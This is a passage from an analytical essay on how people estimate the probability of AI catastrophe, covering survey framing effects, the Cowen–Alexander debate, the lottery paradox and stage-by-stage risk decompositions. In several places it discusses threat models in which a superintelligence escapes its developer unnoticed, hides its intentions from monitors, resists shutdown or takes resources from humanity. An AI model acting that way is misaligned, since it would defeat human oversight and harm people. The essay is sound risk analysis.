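Question format has its largest effect on estimates of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute compared experts on global risks with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of past predictions. It also surveyed 912 college graduates. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 5% among the graduates. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3%, 0.38% and 2%.

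The institute then questioned people from the graduate sample again, this time giving them examples of low probabilities and asking for odds in the form "1 in X" instead of a percentage. The median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

The odds format and the examples were introduced together, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from each. The format could matter because someone who thinks the chance is one in a million has to write 0.0001% as a percentage, and many people would put 1% instead. Examples of very rare events may also make people think that a very small number is expected.

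Earlier work on health risks gives some support to both possibilities. As Bruine de Bruin and Carman recount, critics of a scale that magnified the range from 0% to 1% argued that it artificially pushed people towards low answers. A later version showed the magnified range only to people who had already chosen an answer of 1% or less. It produced fewer answers of exactly 0%, and its answers better predicted people's attitudes and reported behaviour. This suggests that some people have meaningful beliefs about very small risks that an ordinary percentage scale does not show.

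AI researchers don't always give consistent answers either. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who work on machine learning. The median chance they gave to AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%. For the same outcome happening because humans failed to control AI, the median was 10%. The second event is included in the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and many answers were close to the boundary between 5% and 10%, so the gap may just be due to sampling chance. Even so, it would be unwise to read much into the difference between survey medians of 5% and 10%.

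Question format cannot explain every disagreement. The institute's experts and superforecasters answered the same questions and argued for months, with incentives to persuade each other. The experts' median for extinction caused by AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'. A percentage scale might sway one group more than the other, but that claim would need evidence.

The graduates' two medians for extinction cannot both be close to the truth, but comparing them doesn't show which is further off. The weather question has an independent check. Without a forecast, Sunday's chance of being the hottest day is about one in seven, so we can tell which wording misled people. Nobody has a similar check for human extinction, so a critic can't just assume that the percentage answers are inflated and the odds correct, or the reverse.

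Evidence of bias weakens an argument that rests only on what the public believes. A campaigner who cites the public's 5% answer as his only evidence of risk has a serious problem, because the public also answered 1 in 15 million. Anyone who cites the 1 in 15 million as reassurance has the same problem with the 5%. But bias in how someone formed a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. A man who expects to lose the lottery only because he thinks he is unlucky in everything will almost certainly be right.

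## Whether catastrophe is unlikely because it is one possibility among many

People tend to rate catastrophe as less likely when it is listed as one of many futures than when they are asked about it alone. According to the single-scenario argument, the length of the list is a good reason for a low estimate. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a March 2023 post on his blog, Marginal Revolution.

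Cowen argues that recent history has been unusual, in that nearly all Americans alive today have known only American dominance over much of the world and no truly radical change in technology. He thinks AI will bring radical change back and that American dominance is also under strain. He says nobody has been good at predicting the results of such changes beyond the short term. People who saw the first printing presses had no real idea what would follow, which by his account includes the scientific revolution, the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He would still choose to have the printing press.

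From this record he concludes that "Radical agnosticism is the correct response, where all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". In his view, extinction caused by AI is a distant possibility, but so is every other future anyone might imagine. He thinks thoughtful people come to expect extinction because describing how everything gets destroyed is easier than describing how a complicated society holds together, so the longer someone reasons about the future from scratch, the gloomier she becomes. That may well be true of some pessimists, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

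Cowen then imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option, because the calm period is ending with or without AI. He argues that AI would at least bring some benefits along with the upheaval, including help against other existential risks and a longer American lead. If the US waits, China might build the technology instead, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", though he supports work on making AI systems do what people intend and has funded some of it.

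### Alexander's starship

Scott Alexander replied the same month on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He reduces Cowen's reasoning to the claim that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He objects that if astronomers spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody would have any idea what would happen, but that would hardly be a reason to stop worrying.

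Alexander considers three possible better versions of the argument. First, Cowen may mean that things which kill all of humanity are so rare that we need strong evidence to expect one. Alexander answers that this depends on which past events we count, and people can choose them to suit either side. Second, Cowen may mean that anything unproven has a probability of zero. Alexander compares this to doctors who said there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people before anyone had studied the question.

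The single-scenario argument is the version closest to Cowen's words. The starship might carry scientists, missionaries, traders who need uranium or colonists bound for Venus, or it might be an empty wreck. If there are a hundred such stories and the aliens kill everyone in only one, the chance of death is supposedly 1%. Making up more harmless stories could lower it below 0.5%. Alexander objects that the stories are neither equally specific nor equally likely.

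He also complains that "distant possibility" is vague enough to mean 1%, 5–10% or his own estimate of 33%. The complaint is fair, because all of these numbers have supporters. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* describes a December 2024 survey in which the median researcher put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 10%. A quarter said 1% or less, and another quarter said 25% or more.

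Alexander's argument is weaker when he says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This again relies on the principle of indifference, whose results depend on how the possibilities are divided. But he doesn't use the principle to reach his 33%, and he can ask Cowen for a specific case without relying on it.

Cowen replied in *Thursday assorted links* (2023) that Alexander's post was "a gross misrepresentation". He said Alexander had ignored his argument about China and his critical point that all this is happening anyway. Cowen is right that his advice depends heavily on what would happen if America held back, which Alexander's two steps leave out. But Cowen did make the claim about probability in his original essay, and he used it to tell readers that the danger should not impress them. In that essay he also predicted that the good from AI would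 considerably outweigh the bad, which is the kind of long-run forecast he says nobody can make.

### Two hundred futures

Suppose that someone divides everything that could happen after the arrival of superintelligence into 200 outcomes, and has good reason to think them equally likely. Each outcome then has a probability of 0.5%, so every specific scenario is pretty unlikely, just as Cowen says. If 120 of the outcomes are catastrophic, the probability of catastrophe is

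120 × 0.5% = 60%.

If only two possibilities are catastrophic, the probability of catastrophe is 1%. Cowen's premise is true in both cases, so it gives no reason to prefer 1% to 60%.

The argument mistakenly treats a kind of outcome as a single outcome. "An AI built in 2031 kills everyone with an engineered virus" is one scenario, but "AI kills everyone" covers that scenario and every other way it could happen. Similarly, a man of 70 is unlikely to die on any particular day in the next forty years, but he will almost certainly die within that time. The same reasoning would also make survival seem unlikely, because every detailed story in which humanity flourishes is improbable too.

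As with the collider, giving every possibility an equal probability also makes the result depend on how finely someone divides the list. Alexander could lower his estimate of the chance of death by splitting "the aliens want to study us" into many stories, or raise it by splitting the lethal story into different methods of killing, without learning anything about the aliens.

Even when everyone agrees on the list of possible futures, how probable each future is can matter more than how many are catastrophic. If two of the 200 futures are catastrophic and each of those has a probability of 20%, the chance of catastrophe is 40%, and the other 198 average about 0.3% each.

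### When catastrophe really is a narrow target

The argument works if the catastrophic outcomes together have only a small share of the probability. We can show that winning a lottery jackpot is improbable in this way. A large asteroid hitting the Earth this century is also improbable, because astronomers have found and tracked most of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre across, and none of those is on course to hit us. Anyone applying the argument to superintelligence would have to give similar reasons for thinking that catastrophe is improbable.

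In a reply to Cowen that same month, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that such reasons don't exist. He agreed with Cowen about the printing press, nearly every other past technology and even GPT-4, the leading AI model of the time. But he believed that survival needs a special explanation, whereas he thought Cowen was assuming that most futures turn out well and that doom needs one. Like MIRI, he argued that a powerful AI would take control in pursuit of almost any ambitious goal, and he expected most of what it did next to be terrible by human values.

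Mowshowitz also denied that such a forecast requires detailed foresight. Someone who watched early humans master fire could have predicted that they would multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals need, even though she could not have predicted the events of recorded history. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can predict anything without predicting the details, but it is weaker as evidence that broad forecasts are reliable, because Mowshowitz wrote this one knowing how things turned out. The same observer could just as easily have predicted that humans would burn down their forests and starve.

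A useful test is to change the details of a story that ends in catastrophe. If everyone still dies when a different company builds the AI five years later and the AI uses a different method of attack, the story represents a large share of the possible futures, and its improbable details don't make catastrophe improbable. If one ordinary change would save everyone, such as an early accident that frightens governments into acting, catastrophe happens in a smaller share of futures. Mowshowitz expects the outcome to survive nearly all such changes. Anyone who calls catastrophe improbable has to explain why more of them would prevent it.

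Cowen has mostly asked people worried about AI risk to explain their position. On the economist Russ Roberts's podcast in May 2023, he argued that they need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to expand state power to reduce an uncertain risk, according to the summary in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). It is reasonable to ask for a better case, but the lack of one would leave the probability of catastrophe unknown rather than show that it is low.

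In *Sam Altman's exit*, a column published after OpenAI removed Altman as chief executive, Cowen writes that AI is no more dangerous than supervolcanoes, stray asteroids or nuclear war. He thinks it is more likely to lower the total risk than to raise it, because better science helps against all the other dangers. He concedes that nobody has a scientific way to measure whether the total goes up or down. These reasons at least concern how AI would affect the world, rather than how many outcomes are possible.

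In the same column, Cowen also argues that if doom were likely, it should show up in market prices, and it doesn't. Market prices are the right kind of evidence here, since a fall in share prices would reflect fear of every sort of AI catastrophe at once. In *Mistakes in financial economics*, published in August 2026, Cowen (2026) challenges people who fear catastrophe to buy puts, contracts that pay when share prices fall. He suggests that they don't buy them because, deep down, they don't quite believe what they say.

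Whether someone who fears catastrophe should buy puts depends on what she expects to happen before the catastrophe. Suppose a $100 put pays $1,000 if the market crashes within a year. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of sudden extinction that year, but only a 3% chance of a crash that she would live to profit from, she should expect to get back $30, so she would be right not to buy the put. Cowen's challenge is stronger against people who expect years of visible trouble first.

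Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answers that the investment advice he got from people worried about AI safety was mostly to buy, and that buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia paid off well. Someone can expect, without contradiction, that AI will be very profitable for years and then disastrous. *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, an article in the Hindustan Times, argues that the dangers are new, the evidence is thin, and neither buyers nor sellers of insurance know how to price them. If investors can't price the danger, calm markets are only weak evidence that it is small.

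### From improbable to "it won't happen"

People rarely keep a list of small probabilities in mind. They decide that something is too unlikely to happen and stop thinking about it. The American philosopher Henry Kyburg showed in 1961, in *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief*, that this habit leads to trouble when someone applies it to every item on a list. His *lottery paradox* comes from three rules that all look reasonable:

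- If something is probable enough, it is reasonable to believe it.
- If it is reasonable to believe each of several things, it is reasonable to believe all of them together.
- It is never reasonable to believe a contradiction.

In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, one ticket must win. If a 99% probability is enough to make a belief reasonable, it is reasonable to believe that the first ticket will lose, since its chance of losing is 99.9%. The same is true of every other ticket. Together, these beliefs imply that all the tickets will lose, but we know that one will win. Raising the threshold to 99.99% doesn't help, because the same contradiction arises in a lottery with 100,000 tickets.

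The same applies to the 200 futures, each of which has a 99.5% chance of not happening. Someone who rules out every future that unlikely has to rule out all 200, and so believes that nothing will happen at all. If she rules out only the 120 catastrophic ones, she avoids the contradiction, but she now flatly believes that there will be no catastrophe, when the chance of avoiding one is only 40%.

Kyburg himself gave up the rule about combining beliefs. On his view, a person may believe of each lottery ticket that it will lose without believing that they all will. She may likewise dismiss each story of AI catastrophe as she hears it, but she may not combine those dismissals to conclude that no catastrophe will happen. This means she can't always rely on arguments that combine several of her beliefs, though people use such arguments all the time.

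Other philosophers, including Dana Nelkin and Martin Smith, deny that a high probability is enough to justify belief. A woman who reads in the newspaper that her ticket lost can justifiably believe it, even though newspapers may misprint results more often than one time in fourteen million. Before the draw, when she knows only the odds, she should say only that she will almost certainly lose. Smith argues that a misprint would need an explanation, whereas a win would not, since some combination had to come up. On this view, a low probability alone never justifies dismissing a future. The same restriction applies to pessimists, so a 95% chance of extinction based only on counting possibilities would not justify saying outright that everyone will die.

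The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb argues that what someone may believe depends on the question she is asking. If she asks only whether ticket 37 will win, she may believe that it won't, but if she asks which of the thousand tickets will win, she should not rule out any of them. A person can therefore reject a single AI scenario when she considers it alone, but not when she asks which of the 200 futures will happen, which is the question that matters to someone planning for all of them.

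Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher of probability, thought we could do without outright belief and work only with degrees of confidence. The paradox then never arises, because the player gives each ticket a 0.1% chance of winning and never has to decide whether she "believes" it will lose. Similarly, a 0.5% chance of extinction stays at 0.5%, and whether it is small enough to ignore depends on what is at stake and what it would take to reduce it.

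These philosophers disagree about what belief is, but none of their views allows someone to infer that catastrophe won't happen from the fact that each way it could happen is improbable.

### Going ahead without the probability claim

Cowen could drop the claim that catastrophe is unlikely and still recommend going ahead. In an example from Mowshowitz, who did not endorse the numbers, humanity dies with 50% probability if America builds advanced AI quickly and with 75% probability if America leaves it to China. If those are the only two choices, America should build it despite the danger. The recommendation then depends on whether America has other choices and whether leaving it to China is worse.

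Cowen complained that Alexander had ignored important ideas, including *Knightian uncertainty*, the economist Frank Knight's term for uncertainty to which nobody can attach a probability, and Friedrich Hayek's argument that no single mind can gather enough knowledge to plan or predict a complex society. Both ideas are good reasons to distrust a precise 33%, but they are equally good reasons to distrust the word "distant", which is also a judgement of probability. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* makes the more consistent argument that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction that no validated method supports. Someone can accept this without thinking that the true probability is small.

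Staying agnostic is hard, though. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that predictions of AI catastrophe vary so much because "we are clueless". She adds that the superforecasters' low estimates are probably closer to the truth, but someone who was really clueless would have no reason to think so.

The results of stopping AI development are as uncertain as the results of continuing it. A pause might give researchers time to make the technology safe, but it might also hand the lead to a less careful government or leave humanity without AI's help against the next pandemic. If every specific future is a distant possibility, so is the one in which China overtakes America during a pause. Cowen can't use radical agnosticism against the pessimists' forecasts and then rely on his own forecasts about China and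 international agreements, unless he shows that his are easier to make. He might be able to, since his forecasts concern the next few years and he accepts that people can predict the short term, though imperfectly.

Cowen has kept to those forecasts. In March 2026 he published *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* in The Free Press, an American news site, arguing that America's enemies will not slow AI down even if its own government is tempted to. That summer, when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI, he answered, "Not much." In September, however, The Irish Times reported that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run rival AI companies, had both backed calls to slow the pace. Backing a call is much easier than slowing down, and it is little evidence about China, but it makes a slowdown look less impossible than it did in 2023.

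Suppose the first superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The case for holding back is that extinction would be permanent, whereas a government can lift a pause.

- If a five-year delay lets researchers find and fix half of the fatal faults, it raises the chance of survival from 90% to 95%, at the cost of five years of benefits.
- If the delay teaches them nothing, survival stays at 90% and the five years are wasted.
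- If a careless rival uses the delay to build a system with a 15% chance of killing everyone, survival falls to 85%.

Cowen leans towards the second case in his reply to Alexander, where he suggests that we can't make AI safer until we have seen more of the progress. Mowshowitz leans towards the first. He answers the question about the plane by saying that if everyone has to fly eventually, we should work on building a safer plane. Both could be partly right if researchers learn a good deal from existing systems and can study them before anyone builds stronger ones.

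A pause would also cause permanent losses, such as the deaths of people whose diseases AI would have cured, so the permanence of a catastrophe does not settle the matter by itself. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, argues in *My thoughts on AI safety* that people can imagine unforeseen catastrophes from many technologies, including synthetic biology and video games, and that even universal literacy and low child mortality may have set humanity on a path to dwindling away. He is right that a rule against risking irreversible loss would forbid almost everything. His argument is weaker against someone with specific reasons to fear AI, which Mowshowitz thinks he has.

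In his column about Altman, Cowen proposes to set aside the probability of doom and ask the more practical question of what we should do, given that we are not going to stop AI. His answer is to work on making it better and safer. Pessimists can agree with that, but the probability matters again as soon as anyone asks how much speed or money to give up for safety. A measure that removes a tenth of the danger lowers the chance of catastrophe by six percentage points if that chance is 60%, and by a tenth of a point if it is 1%.

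## Multiplying steps and adding up scenarios

Many people try to settle whether the chance of catastrophe is nearer 1% or 60% by splitting the question into smaller ones, estimating each and combining the answers. The result depends heavily on which outcome they describe as needing many things to happen.

Imagine someone who has no firm view about any single step and gives each one 60%. She first lists what an AI catastrophe needs: a company builds superintelligence, its goals are the wrong ones, nobody notices in time, nobody manages to switch it off, and it is able to defeat humanity. The chance that all five happen is

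0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 8%.

She then lists what survival requires: researchers learn how to give an AI the intended goals, every company uses the method, every government enforces it, no criminal steals a system and removes the safeguards, and the method still works on much stronger systems. At 60% each, the chance of survival is now 8% and the chance of catastrophe is 92%. She was equally unsure both times. Both lists are reasonable ways to describe the future, but 60% can't be right for every item on both.

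Multiplying is correct only if each number is a *conditional probability*, here the chance of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. A superintelligence that has the wrong goals and has escaped notice is probably also hard to switch off, so later steps may be much more likely than they look on their own. If the five chances are 60%, 80%, 90%, 90% and 90%, the product is about 35%, more than four times the first answer, even though the first step is no more likely than before.

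### Five stages and 2.6%

In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reached a low number by multiplying probabilities across five stages. Each stage is a way humanity could be saved, and he gives the chance that it works if the earlier ones fail. Max Harms, who works at MIRI on *alignment* (the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend), quotes the stages in a long reply.

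| Way out | Chance it works | Chance it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training aligns them by default | 70% | 30% |
| More sophisticated methods align them | 70% | 30% |
| People catch a near miss and shut the AI down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

Catastrophe needs all five to fail, so its chance is

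0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%.

Bentham's Bulldog considers himself an optimist compared with people who have studied the subject, but he calls a risk of this size insane and wants the world to do much more about it.

Harms accuses him of the *multiple-stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky's name for three combined mistakes. People don't raise the probabilities of later stages enough after assuming that the earlier ones happened. They forget that the outcome can happen without some of the stages. And they avoid numbers near 0% or 100%, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look improbable. In a well-known example, the statistician Nate Silver estimated in 2015 that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by giving him even odds at each of six hurdles. But a candidate who has cleared three of them is probably strong enough to clear the rest, and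 Trump cleared all six.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and denied committing it. He said that he had estimated each stage on the assumption that the other ways out had failed, and doom still seemed far from guaranteed. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply probabilities when an argument needs several things to be true. Harms agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but answers that telling yourself the numbers are conditional isn't enough to avoid the fallacy.

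The second and third rows show what could go wrong. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be easy, so that any serious method has a 95% chance of working, or hard, so that it has a 45% chance. Ordinary training then has a 70% chance of working. But if it fails, the probability that alignment is hard rises from 50% to 92%, and the chance that a more sophisticated method works falls to 49%. Putting 49% in the third row raises the final answer from 2.6% to 4.4%. These numbers are invented, and Bentham's Bulldog may already have allowed for this. If he did, naming a fallacy isn't enough, and Harms has to show that 70% is too high for the third row.

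Harms has better evidence in the review's remark about taking "the outside view on each step", which means judging each step by general considerations instead of its details. He answers with a parody. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity must survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. Someone who knows nothing special about 2093 might feel that a 99% chance of surviving that year is reasonable. But a 99% chance in each of a hundred years gives a 63% chance of doom. Lowering that to 8% requires about a 99.92% chance of survival each year, and few people have an intuition for the difference between 99% and 99.92%.

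The 2.6% also covers only misaligned AI. Harms mentions other routes to disaster, such as people using an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, or humans gradually losing influence because they can't compete. Bentham's Bulldog separately put the risk from misuse at 8%. If the two figures don't overlap, his total is 10.6%, so quoting 2.6% as his estimate of the whole danger from AI leaves out most of it.

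Splitting an estimate into stages doesn't always shrink it much. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, reports a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. Their average probabilities for six steps to catastrophe multiply to 18.7%, compared with 23.2% when they estimated the overall probability directly. The sample is small, and people who make both kinds of estimate may adjust one to fit the other.

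The essay's own best estimate is still only 1.6%, because it looks at how widely people's answers are spread. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, each of which is either 10% or 90% likely, with no way to tell which. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of them are below 10%, since one unlikely step makes the whole chain unlikely. But their average is 25%, which is the probability someone should use if they can't tell which of the four is right. The essay says its result holds only under "quite specific structural assumptions", above all that catastrophe needs every step. If survival needed two uncertain steps instead, the same reasoning would make most of the possibilities look dangerous.

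### Three routes to survival

An optimist might instead list hopeful scenarios and add up their chances. Perhaps governments agree to a halt, or alignment turns out to be easy, or AI systems keep each other in check. If each has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one happens depends on how they are connected:

- If no two of them can happen together, it is 20% + 20% + 20% = 60%.
- If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 49%.
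- If they succeed or fail together, it is 20%.

The three might succeed or fail together if they all depended on a clear early warning that frightened companies and governments into acting. We can't tell which total is right from the three separate estimates alone.

Pessimists have to answer the same question about dependence. MIRI argues that a superintelligence could try many ways of taking over at once and would need only one to work. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each would give a 65% chance of at least one success. If all ten depend on the AI first copying itself out of its developer's computers unnoticed, the chance could be as low as 10%.

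Yudkowsky made a related point on the prediction site Manifold, where he set up a market on why AI might turn out okay, with 15 different stories as options. In the description, he warned that splitting only one outcome into many stories makes that outcome seem more likely, much as rewording the question did in Fox and Rottenstreich's experiments. He called this the counterpart of the multiple-stage fallacy and wrote that his 15 stories did not make a good outcome any more likely. Fifteen stories about doom would not make doom any more likely either. A list can still be useful, because a person who learns of a route to survival she had never considered has some reason to raise her estimate of survival. If that route overlaps with routes she has already counted, she should raise her estimate by less than the route's own probability.

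The market's percentages are also easy to misread. In *Arguably the most important topic about which a prediction market has yet been run*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter called Jennifer sorts the stories into groups that she tries to keep from overlapping. Her largest group gets 32%, and "other" gets 22.6%. She points out that all these percentages are conditional on things going well. If the chance of that is 20%, her largest group accounts for only 6.4 of those 20 percentage points.

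### When two thirds of the safeguards work

In the comments under MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky describes developers who test their safety measures on AI systems too weak to kill everyone, and then have to rely on those measures with systems that can. In his example, two dozen things change in between. The developers see early signs of twelve and think of six more, which leaves six surprises. Two thirds of their solutions survive the surprises and the rest fail. "Now you're dead," he concludes. Another commenter objected that two thirds should be plenty if the solutions back each other up and fail for different reasons. In the commenter's example, several monitors check an AI for bad thoughts, and one alarm is enough for people to shut it down.

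Suppose there are six measures, each with a two-thirds chance of working.

| How the measures are connected | Chance of safety |
|---|---|
| All six must work, and they fail independently | 9% |
| One is enough, and they fail independently | 99.9% |
| They all work or all fail together | 67% |

Yudkowsky has in mind measures that each deal with a different problem, so that none can replace another, while his critic has in mind several defences against the same problem. A real safety plan would contain both kinds. For example, if one of five monitors misses a plot, another may catch it, but none of them can replace a manager who is willing to switch off a profitable product.

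Backups also help less when one thing can defeat all of them. An AI that can hide its intentions from one monitor may be able to hide them from similar monitors too. Another commenter, defending the essay, listed several hopeful scenarios and gave each some chance of working, but did not combine the chances because their failures seemed correlated.

Other commenters doubted that so many things would change at once. They argued that if AI improves gradually, most surprises should come one at a time, so developers could fix one problem before facing the next. Yudkowsky answered that even with gradual progress, people must at some point rely for the first time on measures whose failure would kill them. He is right that testing can't remove this risk entirely, but that doesn't show that the measures would probably fail.

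### Four survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive AI. They describe four ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
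- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They look ahead a few thousand years, and they count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to control their own destiny as destruction. To estimate its probability, they multiply the chance that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Hawthorne and his co-authors work this out for several imaginary people, who give each story the following chances of success:

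| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

For the alignment fan, for example, the chance of destruction is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%. The pessimist thinks each failure is nine times as likely as the strong optimist does, so her final figure is 6,561 times as high. The paper argues that every story faces serious difficulties, that the strong optimist is therefore unreasonable, and that the chance of destruction is significant, say at least 5%. Even someone who is 80% sure of a plateau needs to be 75% sure of alignment or oversight to bring that chance down to 5%.

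Kate Vredenburgh remarks in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) that debates about AI usually assume humanity will survive and then look for ways it might not, whereas this analysis starts from destruction. That makes optimists explain why they expect survival, but it doesn't change the arithmetic, because catastrophe still requires every way out to fail. The same is true for Bentham's Bulldog, whose five stages are effectively survival stories. He arrives at 2.6% and the alignment fan at 21.6% mainly because they give the ways out different chances. The method can also be abused in the same way, since anyone who keeps inventing stories and giving each a 50% chance can lower the moderate optimist's 6.25% to 3.1% with a fifth story and 1.6% with a sixth.

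In discussing oversight, though, the authors treat survival as the outcome that requires many things to happen. People would have to keep control of ever more powerful systems for thousands of years, and small risks accumulate. Keeping the total risk below 5% for 3,000 years would require an average risk of about 1 in 58,000 a year. But if the risk is 1% in the first year and then falls by a tenth every year, the total stays below 10% however long humanity lasts. The authors expect the risk to jump whenever AI gains abilities that existing safety methods can't handle. This further forecast is plausible, but it needs its own support.

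Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, argues that the paper poses no significant challenge to the alignment story. One of its arguments is that AI systems will promote some people's welfare over others' and so come into conflict with humans. Svarc replies that nation-states do this too, and that showing they will destroy humanity would require a concrete account of how the conflict leads to destruction. Another argument is that power helps with almost any goal. Svarc gives the example of a father, who needs some power to care for his children but isn't always better off with more. He thinks the paper would have to show that, for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power is an AI's best option even if doing so destroys humanity. He also finds the paper's examples of failed training too weak to support its conclusion.

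In their responses, Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to the points about conflict and power, but say they never claimed to prove that alignment would fail, and that their arguments only have to make success less likely. They add that states avoid war partly because each can hurt the others, whereas humans may have no way to deter a far more powerful AI. This is a good reason not to take much comfort from the comparison with states, but it leaves open how likely an AI is to want something that requires destroying humanity.

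How much this dispute matters depends on the other three stories. If Svarc persuaded the pessimist to raise her probability of alignment from 10% to 90%, her estimated chance of destruction would fall from 65.6% to 7.3%. But she would need positive reasons for the 90%, and Svarc makes no specific claims about what goals future AI systems will have.

### What a fair decomposition has to state

Anyone who publishes such a calculation should state the assumptions behind each number, including what people do about the danger. Harms objects to giving "we might stop" as a reason for a low estimate, because MIRI is asking for a ban. For example, the cultural plateau fan puts the chance of destruction at 47.9%, but that figure includes a substantial chance that humanity bans the research. Without a ban, her figure is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 68.4%, and a government deciding whether to support a ban should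 look at the higher number.

The author should also explain how the items affect each other. Marco Grossi (2025) describes *What are the odds?*, his commentary on the survival stories, as a reminder of the philosophical limits of "linear" models of risk. In an example from the original paper, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Better oversight makes a ban less likely here, so someone who raises her estimate for oversight can't simply leave her estimate for a ban unchanged.

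Finally, the author should say what is missing from the list. Dung observes that overlooking a way to survive makes the estimated risk too high, while overlooking a disaster when adding up separate ones makes it too low. He therefore suggests doing both calculations and treating the results as upper and lower bounds. Comparing them also exposes some mistakes. If a woman's survival stories leave a 6% chance of destruction, but she thinks misuse of AI alone has an 8% chance of causing it, she has to change at least one of those numbers.

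Dung argues that adding a row for "other" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness or a babysitter who cancels. That works well because people know from experience why guests don't turn up. Nobody has comparable experience of surviving superintelligence, so Cappelen and colleagues' list could be missing more than they think.

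## Whether most possible outcomes of superintelligence are bad

Cappelen and colleagues listed the ways humanity might survive and estimated the probability of each. The losing-tickets argument instead starts from the whole range of possibilities. MIRI claims that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us, and that most of the states of the world it could try to produce would be incompatible with human life.

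The claim about states of the world is easy to accept as physics. People need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and nearly any rearrangement of the matter on Earth would take away at least one of them. But this is a reason to expect a bad outcome only if the AI sets out to rearrange most of the world. Nearly any rearrangement of a house's bricks, pipes and wires would make it uninhabitable, yet a plumber who mends a tap leaves it habitable because the job affects so little of it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligence that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Taking people's atoms for some other use would just delay the delivery.

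The claim about goals needs separate support, because an AI can do terrible things to achieve a harmless result. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an AI is told to cure cancer quickly and gives tumours to every living person so that it can test millions of drugs. A world without cancer is compatible with human life, so to judge whether a goal is bad for people, we also need to know what the AI would do to achieve it.

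### What "most" means when the list never ends

Most lottery combinations lose, meaning more than half of them do. We can't count possible goals this way, because there are infinitely many of them. Whole numbers have the same problem. In the usual order, nine tenths of the first million are not multiples of ten. But multiples and non-multiples both go on forever, so we can instead list nine multiples of ten, then one other number, then nine more multiples, and so on. Every whole number still appears exactly once, but now nine tenths of the list are multiples of ten. "Most" makes sense for whole numbers only because we have a usual order for them.

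Goals have no standard order. For every goal that would lead an AI to kill everyone, such as making as many paperclips as possible, there is another goal of doing the same thing while leaving people and the Earth alone. Each harmless goal also has deadly variants. Similarly, Gallow proves that if two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour each action over the other.

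A pessimist could reply that the paperclip goal with an exception for people is more complicated than the goal without it, and that complicated goals deserve less weight. That may well be right, but he is then weighting goals rather than counting them. He has to defend the weighting, just as someone who spreads probability evenly over the cubes' side lengths has to defend using lengths instead of volumes.

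### Many goals, the same means

MIRI's better support for its claim doesn't require a count. It argues that an AI with almost any unintended goal would do the same few dangerous things:

- **It would take resources.** Air, sunlight, water, food and even human bodies consist of matter and energy that an AI could use for something else.
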